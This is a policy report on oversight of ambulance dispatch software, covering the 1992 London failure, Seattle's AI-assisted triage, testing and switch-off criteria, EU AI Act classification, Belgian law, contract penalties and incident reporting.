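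Overriding also has to be easy. If accepting a proposal takes one click, but rejecting it means finding another ambulance, calling its crew and typing an explanation, a dispatcher with six patients waiting will tend to accept. Targets can further discourage overrides. If a carrier judges its dispatchers by kilometres per ride, an override in the straight-road example adds 10 km to the dispatcher's figures, while the 35 minutes it saves the patient aren't counted. There is little direct research on how targets affect overrides, but London's ambulance service once made overriding almost impossible, partly because it was under pressure to meet a response-time target.

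### London, 1992

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began relying on a computer system to choose which ambulances to send. At the worst point that day, callers waited an average of up to ten minutes for someone to answer the telephone. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. The official account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), by a team of three led by the head of another ambulance service.

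The designers wanted the system to find the nearest available ambulance, not to save kilometres, and managers hoped it would help them meet national response-time standards. Previously, staff wrote each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the control room, and an allocator for one of three divisions chose the ambulance. With the new system, the call-taker could accept the software's choice if that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient. An allocator would step in only if no ambulance was that close.

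The service signed the main contract in August 1991 and wanted the complete system by 8 January 1992. Most potential suppliers had raised concerns about the timetable, but the service told them it was not negotiable. The service accepted the lowest tender, from a small software house with no experience of similar systems.

After the deadline passed, the service introduced the system in pieces during 1992. The software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and an error in a formula made it miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Radio blackspots, faulty equipment and crews who pressed the wrong button gave it false information about other ambulances. But allocators still had paper records and worked alongside the radio operators, so they could correct the data and override bad proposals.

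At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers took away those safeguards. They rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, removed the paper backup and combined the three divisions. Staff were to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. The service's own list still contained 81 unresolved problems, two of which it had classed as severe.

As the morning got busier, the software lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to the same patient, or sent a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Each discrepancy generated an error message, and messages that nobody dealt with generated more. The growing queue slowed the computer, and messages disappeared off the top of the screen. Patients rang back to ask where their ambulance was, which kept other callers waiting. Frustrated crews may have made the data worse by taking a different vehicle or failing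 to report what they were doing. Ambulances carried fewer emergency patients on both 26 and 27 October than the daily average for that month, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy.

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to a partly manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer ran out of memory and froze. Three weeks earlier a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. The backup server did not take over because the supplier had never set it up for the partly manual method. Staff reverted to pen and paper, and the disruption was small because few people call at that hour.

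The inquiry found no support for the widely publicised claim that the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, though *Safety failure*, an account of computer failures in medicine, repeats a figure of about 20. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, almost a year before the breakdown, and had not blamed the service for any of the deaths. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts, which may have encouraged the belief that there were 20 victims.

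The delays may have killed patients despite the coroners' findings. Suppose late ambulances reduce the chance of survival by 6 percentage points for each of 50 patients in cardiac arrest. On average, three more of them will die, but most of the 50 would have died anyway, so a coroner who examines the cases one at a time can't tell which deaths the delays caused.

The inquiry still supported computerised dispatch, as did everyone who gave evidence to it. It recommended bringing the system back in stages, with the software's choices serving at first "only as suggestions to human allocators". It said call takers should be able to send ambulances on the software's advice only after the service had total confidence in the software.

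### Seattle, from 2022

The Seattle case concerns a different decision, whether a caller gets an ambulance straight away, and does not involve minimising kilometres. The city's fire department handles medical 911 calls, and a contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), provides most of the basic ambulance transport. In February 2022 dispatchers began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line that AMR runs from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual consultation, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an ambulance.

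Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. According to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*, it transferred about 7,400 in 2024, and in 14% of these a ride-share car took the patient to an emergency department. AMR says nurses order a car only if the patient agrees.

The department changed AMR's contract at the same time. Until then, ambulances for 911 callers had to arrive within an hour. The new terms removed the time limit for ambulances that nurses ordered, and the city stopped tracking how long those patients waited.

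Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with severe knee pain on 8 April 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where a nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. She called 911 four more times that evening, and dispatchers told her to keep waiting. When an ambulance reached her building, more than ten hours after her first call, she did not answer her phone and the crew left. Someone found her body in her apartment six weeks later.

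Her estate sued the city and AMR in 2025. The defendants denied causing her death and called the lawsuit speculative. Someone had used her phone about two days after the 911 calls, which suggested she had survived the night. The medical examiner, without an autopsy, gave the cause of death as probable heart disease. The estate's medical experts argued that lying immobile for so long had probably made her heart problems worse. The judge refused to dismiss the case and found that the city owed her a duty of care.

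A jury was due to hear the lawsuit in September 2026. That summer, the estate dropped the city from the case and then immediately settled with AMR on confidential terms (Beekman, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*, The Seattle Times). No court has decided whether the wait contributed to the woman's death.

When Hogan called, the fire department used software from the Danish company Corti only to check the quality of completed calls, so it did not prompt the dispatcher to transfer her. Live prompts began 20 months later, in December 2023. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, wrongly suggests that the software contributed to a wrongful death lawsuit. The nurse line and the contract were enough to allow a ten-hour wait without the software.

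The software could still expose more people to such waits. It analyses every medical call and displays a message when it identifies one as suitable for the nurse line. In a Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the software with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department later corrected this figure to 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

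If the prompts caused most of that increase, Seattle's dispatchers were more responsive than Copenhagen's. One possible reason is that a transfer reduces a busy dispatcher's work, whereas a cardiac arrest alert adds to it. But Sayre, also a researcher in the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, and they did not.

Seattle's fire department says that its dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says that its role is to support trained dispatchers, who make every decision. City council member Rob Saka told KIRO 7 that people must remain involved from end to end (*‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). Dispatchers do remain involved, but neither they nor the city can see what happens to the patient afterwards. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the software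 improved outcomes. Without a record of waits, it can't tell whether the extra transfers left more people waiting for hours.

Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the software. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, said that tracking the waits was up to AMR, because calls to the nurse line had left the city's system. The department could ask for stricter terms, but AMR, which signed a new five-year contract in 2025, would have to agree. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track the waits. Tim Burgess, a former deputy mayor, has called it a mistake to stop, according to EMS1.

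An early warning also went largely unheeded. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a city technology officer told the department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls could be unfair to some callers, and recommended sharing details with the public. The risks she identified included bias based on accent, disability and race. The public did not learn about the live prompts until June 2026. Experts want the city to suspend them until it completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

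### Testing software silently

A service can learn a lot about dispatch software before any patient depends on it by running a silent trial, in which the program calculates an assignment for every real request but dispatchers work as usual and do not see it. The researchers in Copenhagen and Sweden did something similar in their control groups, recording the alerts and risk scores without displaying them.

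Some emergency centres have begun even more cautiously. *AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) describes European pilots of transcription and translation software. The Basque centre used 25 simulated calls, partly to avoid disrupting real ones, and the Czech centre made about 70 test calls. Simulated calls are a sensible way to start testing transcription, but they would not show how an assignment program handles a real fleet on a busy afternoon.

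For each request, the log should record the ambulance the software chose, the nearest suitable one it rejected, and when each could have arrived. The difference between the two arrival times is the delay the software would have caused. After a month, the service could list every patient whose delay would have exceeded 10 minutes and check whether there was a good reason for it.

A silent trial is a fair test of single choices but not of a whole day, because once the dispatcher and the software choose different ambulances, the real fleet is no longer where the software's plan would have put it. The service has to replay the whole day in a simulation instead. A silent trial also can't show how dispatchers will respond to the software's proposals. The next stage should be the one the London inquiry recommended, in which the software suggests an ambulance and the dispatcher decides, preferably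 in one district at first. The log should then include every override and the dispatcher's reason for it.

Logging has to continue after the trial because the software's performance can get worse over time. In Sweden, a committee monitored how closely the risk scores matched patients' condition when the ambulance arrived. The researchers retrained the model after its performance appeared to decline early in the trial. In Copenhagen, the software processed only 75% of emergency calls because it was often out of service.

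### What an average hides

Once the software is in use, the sickest patients can wait longer even while the average response time, the obvious figure to monitor, improves. The table illustrates this with an invented service that receives 1,000 calls a month.

| Patients | Calls | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, critical | 40 | 7 min | 7 min |
| Town, other | 760 | 10 min | 9 min |
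| Villages, critical | 10 | 10 min | 18 min |
| Villages, other | 190 | 14 min | 15 min |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10.64 min | 10.15 min |

The overall average wait falls by about half a minute because 760 less urgent patients in the town each wait a minute less, but critical patients in the villages wait eight minutes longer. If they were in cardiac arrest, their chance of survival would fall from 3.6% to 0.5% according to the Ontario survival formula.

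Managers need to compare waits by both severity and area to see the eight-minute increase for critical patients in the villages. If they separate the figures only by severity, the average wait of all 50 critical patients rises from 7.6 to 9.2 minutes, which a manager might attribute to bad weather. The wait in the villages rises by just over a minute when the figures are separated only by area.

However, ten patients a month are too few for a reliable average, since one blocked road could distort it. For small groups, the service should also look at individual cases in the log. A single case can show that something went wrong, for example if a critical patient waited 18 minutes while a suitable ambulance stood idle 10 minutes away.

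Deaths and complaints need the same individual attention. Whenever a patient dies or suffers serious harm after the software has rejected a nearer ambulance, someone independent of the carrier and the supplier should examine the log. Complaints can reveal problems that the log misses, such as an ambulance that was recorded as on time but had gone to the wrong entrance. Someone also has to look for patterns in them. In the early 1990s London's ambulance service received about 100 written complaints a week and had a backlog of more than 900. People told the inquiry that the service did not seem to recognise trends, even when many complaints concerned the same issue.

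### When to switch it off

Before the service starts using the software, it should decide what would make it switch the software off, while nobody's reputation depends on it yet. London's board knew of continuing problems but repeatedly accepted its executives' assurances that these were under control, and never commissioned a full independent review. Someone outside the team that introduced the software, such as the medical director, should therefore have the power to stop it.

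If the software even once sends a critical patient a farther ambulance to save money while a nearer suitable one is free, the service should stop using it for emergencies and resume only after finding and fixing the cause.

Planned rides need a numerical threshold, because some long waits are unavoidable. Suppose a carrier makes 500 rides a week, and before the software arrived 2% of patients, or about 10 a week, waited more than an hour. The carrier could agree to switch the software off if 20 or more patients waited that long in any week. If the rate were still 2% and long waits occurred independently, chance alone would trigger a switch-off about once in six years. If the software had raised the rate to 5%, the carrier would have about an 87% chance of detecting it in the first week. Long waits tend to cluster on snowy days, so false alarms would be more frequent than this, but an unnecessary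 week without the software does little harm.

That is true only if the dispatchers can still manage without the software. They need an up-to-date list of free ambulances, a simple rule such as sending the closest suitable one, and regular practice, for example one quiet shift a month with the software turned off.

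## Law, contracts and incident reporting

A carrier that saves money by sending distant ambulances has little reason to adopt these checks unless a law or a contract requires them. The European Union's AI Act will require several of them for emergency dispatch from December 2027, but only if the software counts as AI. The Act probably does not cover planned transport, the service that best fits the Belgian allegation. Patients who use planned transport depend mainly on the terms that insurance funds and hospitals write into their contracts with carriers.

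### Emergency dispatch in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems for classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritising those dispatches, and triaging emergency patients. A system's classification depends on the purpose its supplier states in the instructions, technical documents and sales material.

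The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Regulators will probably start from the guidelines, even though they are not law.

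The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of high-risk software, including programs that sort 112 calls by urgency and route responders, and programs that listen to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency, as the Copenhagen program did. Software that only transcribes calls is not considered high-risk. None of the examples is a program that only picks the vehicle, but point 5(d) of Annex III covers dispatching itself, so the omission hardly matters.

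A program that ranks ambulances and proposes one probably still counts as high-risk under the Act if a dispatcher approves each choice. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the European Commission would exempt a display that shows rescuers where casualties are without ranking them. But a system that recommends where to send staff during a wildfire is high-risk even though people make the decisions. The ambulance program is much more like the wildfire system than the display.

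### Whether route optimisation counts as AI

Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This almost certainly includes a program that has learned from past calls which ambulance to send. A program that applies only rules written by people falls outside the definition, so one that simply sends the closest idle ambulance is almost certainly excluded.

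Conventional route optimisation is a borderline case. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up well-established optimisation methods, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), gives a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth as an example of an excluded system. A supplier could argue that allocating ambulances to patients is the same kind of task.

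Conventus Law's *EU* calls the exclusion odd because many AI tools just solve optimisation problems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, falls outside the definition of an AI system when it improves optimisation but inside it when used for other purposes.

The law gives critics some support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation" in a list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems. This entry would make little sense if no optimisation program could be AI, although the list does not change the Act's definition of AI.

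It is therefore unclear whether a solver that only minimises kilometres counts as AI. Adding a component that learns driving times from past journeys would probably make the whole system AI, but the patient in the straight-road example would still wait 40 minutes. Whether the software counts as AI is a poor basis for deciding which patients get protection. Until a court settles the matter, a public buyer should treat any program that chooses emergency ambulances as high-risk.

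### 112, planned rides and mixed fleets

| System | Classification under point 5(d), if it is AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 112 dispatch | High-risk | Whether a conventional optimiser is AI |
| Planned transport | Not high-risk | Whether the program also judges staff |
| One program for both | High-risk | Where one system ends and another begins |

Planned transport falls outside point 5(d) because it is not an emergency first response service. The European Commission describes emergency first response services as giving immediate help, particularly where there is a direct risk to life, health, property or the environment. It considers software for scheduling medical appointments, its closest example to planned transport, to be outside point 5(d).

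A different entry, point 4(b), could still apply. It covers AI systems that allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitor their performance, so a planner that gave the tightest schedules to the crews with the fastest records might be high-risk. The Act would then apply because of the risk to the crews' working conditions, not the risk of a patient waiting two hours.

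If a program handles both emergency and non-emergency patients, the share of emergency work probably doesn't affect whether it is high-risk. In its guidance on banks, the European Commission considers a system high-risk if any of its purposes is high-risk, even if that isn't the main one. By the same reasoning, a program that planned 95 dialysis rides for every five emergencies would be high-risk.

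Classification is harder when one program plans the day's rides and passes a list of free ambulances to another, which handles emergencies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, regulators would assess components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. But in the Commission's banking example, a model is not high-risk merely because it supplies input to a credit-scoring system. By that reasoning, the planning program might fall outside the rules, even though it determines which ambulances are left for emergencies. In Belgium this is mostly hypothetical, because 112 centres may dispatch only services with a federal agreement.

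Under Article 25, a carrier that buys software for planned rides and then uses it for emergencies takes on the legal duties of a supplier, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The original supplier has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system.

### Duties for a high-risk system

The Act divides duties between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The interior ministry would be the user for 112 dispatch outside Brussels. A service that writes its own software has both sets of duties.

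The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable dangers to health, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Sending a distant ambulance is a foreseeable result of minimising fleet kilometres, as even an example with one patient and two vehicles shows. For systems that do not learn from data, the Act's data-quality rules apply only to the test data. Those data must still represent the people and places the system will serve, so a test based only on Antwerp would not be adequate for the Ardennes.

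A high-risk system must also record events automatically, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The supplier and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not specifically require the logs to show which ambulances the program rejected, although that is the most important evidence in a case like this. Six months is also short, since the Seattle family sued about three years after the emergency calls.

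The design must let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The service must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. A dispatcher whose manager punishes extra kilometres arguably lacks that authority, even with an override button on the screen.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk AI systems. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how staff will supervise the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The European Union's amendment lets the organisation reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

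Serious incidents include those in which the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The definition can include a program that worked exactly as its designers intended, because no malfunction is required. The supplier must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. This works only if the ambulance service tells the supplier what happened to the patient. The Act requires the service to inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

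### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, including emergency dispatch, to 2 December 2027, citing a lack of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For AI in products such as medical devices, which could include some triage software, they apply from 2 August 2028.

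If a system is already on the market or in use when the rules begin, they apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt, so a supplier that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling unchanged copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a ministry's dispatch program, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private carrier's program may have no final deadline.

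Changing the objective from kilometres to response time looks like a significant design change, but adding a penalty for waiting might not be one, particularly if the program already had a setting for it. Regulators should give guidance on such changes so that the rules do not discourage services from making their software safer.

### What Belgian law requires

The federal interior and health ministries govern 112 response, and the regions license planned transport. Belgium's 1964 law on urgent medical aid describes that aid as suitable help provided without delay. According to Healthy Belgium, the 112 centre sends the most appropriate resource for the patient's condition. "Appropriate" could justify sending a better-equipped crew from further away or keeping an ambulance in a village, but it would be hard to use it to justify saving fuel.

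The explicit rule about journey time applies to the choice of hospital, not the choice of ambulance. A short addition to the rules for 112 centres could close this gap by requiring them to send the suitable crew that can arrive first, unless they record a medical or coverage reason for choosing another. Each centre's medical director, an emergency physician who supervises the quality of care, would be well placed to review the exceptions.

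The rules for planned transport deal mainly with licences, vehicles and crews. The Observatoire des maladies chroniques drew up a list of basic principles from Flemish and Brussels rules and Walloon drafts. The list includes safety, comfort, equal treatment and a free choice of carrier, but no maximum wait. The right to choose a carrier is little help to patients who find out which ambulance is coming only once it is late.

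### Complaints and compensation

A patient can complain about a 112 centre's decision first to the centre and then, outside Brussels, to the Federal Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal services. Complaints about treatment by a doctor or nurse go to an ombudsperson under the 2002 law on patients' rights. For planned rides in Flanders, the patient complains first to the carrier and can then turn to the regional commission.

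The AI Act adds two routes. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the part that a high-risk system played in it. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list these rights among the exceptions. But they will be of little use to ambulance patients until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

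Data protection law already lets patients ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which should include the times of their own ambulance ride. They have no similar right to the positions of other ambulances, which they would need to show that a nearer one was free.

To win damages in court, a patient normally has to prove a fault, a loss and a causal link. The causal link is the hardest to prove, because most people in cardiac arrest die even when help comes quickly. However, Belgian courts can award compensation for a lost chance of survival. In the earlier example, an ambulance that took 12 minutes instead of 4 cut the chance of survival from about 15% to 2%. The family could seek compensation for the loss of those 13 percentage points without proving that the patient would have lived.

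Belgium also has a Fund for Medical Accidents, which examines claims free of charge and can compensate serious injuries even when nobody was at fault. It covers harm from health care, but it is unclear whether that includes choosing an ambulance. A patient who simply got home three hours late would not meet its threshold for serious harm.

A claim against the software supplier may soon become easier. A 2024 EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, whether or not it is AI. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for countries to adopt it into national law. Courts will be able to order a supplier to disclose evidence and will be able to presume a defect if it refuses. The supplier could still argue that the program was sound and that the carrier chose a bad objective.

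### How a contract sets the objective

For planned transport, the contract probably affects the program's choices more than any of these laws. A carrier's profit from a day's rides is roughly:

profit = R − cK − pW

Here R is what the buyer pays for the rides, c is the carrier's cost per kilometre, K is the fleet's total kilometres, p is the penalty per minute of waiting and W is the total minutes that incur it. If R is the same whichever ambulances go, the most profitable plan is the one that minimises:

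K + (p/c)W

This is the earlier objective with λ = p/c, so the buyer sets the value of a patient's time when it sets the penalty per minute. At €2 per kilometre, sending the near ambulance on the straight road becomes more profitable once the penalty exceeds the earlier threshold of 57 cents a minute.

The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. A penalty that starts only after a one-hour window would not change the choice on the straight road. A flat fine of €15 for any wait over 30 minutes would not change it either, because the carrier saves €20 by sending the far ambulance. A flat fine would also give the carrier no reason to hurry once a pickup was late.

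Payment per kilometre can add to the carrier's incentive to send a more distant ambulance. If a contract paid €2 for each kilometre driven to the patient as well as for the ride itself, the far ambulance would earn the carrier €70 more than the near one, on top of the €20 saving. Paying only for the distance driven with the patient on board removes the €70 incentive.

Award criteria decide which carrier gets the work. Suppose carrier A bids €100 per ride and is late for 10% of patients, while carrier B bids €104 and is late for 2%. The buyer awards up to 70 points for price (70 × lowest bid ÷ carrier's bid) and up to 30 for punctuality (30 × share of rides on time). A wins with 97.0 points to B's 96.7. If the punctuality points instead rise evenly from 0 at 90% on time to 30 at 100%, B wins by 91.3 to 70. The public notice for Mutas's Flemish tender states only that price is not the sole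 criterion. The other criteria are in the procurement documents, so it is not clear from the notice whether punctuality counts.

There may be several contracts between the patient and the software, so a penalty that an insurance fund imposes on its booking centre will not affect the software unless the booking centre passes it on to the carrier.

### Terms a buyer should require

A fund or hospital could start from the following terms and adjust the numbers after testing them on past rides.

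1. The carrier will never send an urgent patient a later-arriving ambulance to save money when a suitable one that can arrive sooner is free.
2. For planned rides, waiting starts at the agreed pickup time or when the patient is ready, whichever is later. It ends when the crew reaches the patient.
3. The carrier pays €1 for each minute of waiting after the first 10, and €3 for each minute after the first 45.
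4. The buyer pays for kilometres with the patient on board, not for the drive to the patient.
5. The carrier reports every ride it refuses and the municipality where the patient was waiting.
6. Dispatchers may reject any assignment, and the carrier will not hold the extra kilometres against them.
7. For every ride, the carrier records which suitable ambulances were free, when each could have arrived, why the software rejected any nearer one and who made the final choice. It keeps these records for five years.
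8. The buyer and any independent investigator can see the records and the objective function within five working days. Patients can see the records of their own rides.
9. The carrier gives 30 days' notice before changing the objective, its weights or its limits, and shows how the change would have affected the previous month's waits.
10. The carrier reports any death or serious harm within 24 hours if the software had rejected a nearer ambulance. The buyer can order it to stop using the software the same day.

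With these penalties, sending the far ambulance on the straight road would save the carrier €20 and cost it €30. Carriers will raise their bids to cover the penalties they expect, so the fund's members will pay for part of the improvement. Carriers might also refuse rides in remote villages, where long waits are more likely, so the buyer needs the figures on refusals.

Five years matches the usual Belgian time limit for claiming damages, which runs from when the victim learns of the harm and who is responsible. The carrier must also secure these terms from its software supplier before signing, because the supplier may regard the objective function as a trade secret. EU law requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. A carrier that buys a conventional planner for dialysis rides has to negotiate such an agreement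 itself.

### Reporting a distant ambulance

Incident reports can help other services avoid the same mistake. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a standard form for the OECD that countries can adapt. It has 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

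The form defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. A critical patient's wait for a distant ambulance is an incident if the patient deteriorates during it, and a hazard if the patient comes to no harm. The hazard is still worth reporting because the next patient may be harmed.

| What an investigator needs | Where it fits in the OECD form |
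|---|---|
| Operator, software, date and country | Optional items |
| Harm to the patient | Mandatory items on severity and type of harm |
| Request time and promised pickup time | Free text only |
| Position and status of each ambulance | Free text or supporting material |
| Nearest suitable ambulance and its arrival time | Free text or supporting material |
| Objective function and constraints | No specific item, though one asks about the AI model |
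| The dispatcher's part in the choice | Partly covered by items on autonomy and human error |
| Result of rerunning the program with another objective | Optional item on how to reproduce the incident |

Someone reporting the Belgian allegation to a public incident database could fill in most of the mandatory items. They could describe it, call it a hazard and select physical harm without giving the operator, the software or the date. They could not provide the required supporting material, because there is none. Requiring such material is a sensible minimum for a public database, but a newspaper article could meet the requirement without showing why the program rejected the nearer ambulance.

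The form is meant to make reports from many countries and industries comparable, so this is not really a defect. Perset and colleagues accept that some sectors may need additional guidelines, for example to get information about causes from organisations with privileged access. For ambulances, a one-page supplement could add fields for the missing times, positions and settings. The health ministry could collect it for 112 calls and the regions for planned rides.

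The supplement should cover all dispatch software, whether or not it is AI, because a nurse who reports that a patient waited three hours cannot know what kind of program chose the ambulance. It should also accept reports about groups of rides, because no single late journey from dialysis would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, even if the same patients waited an extra hour three times a week.
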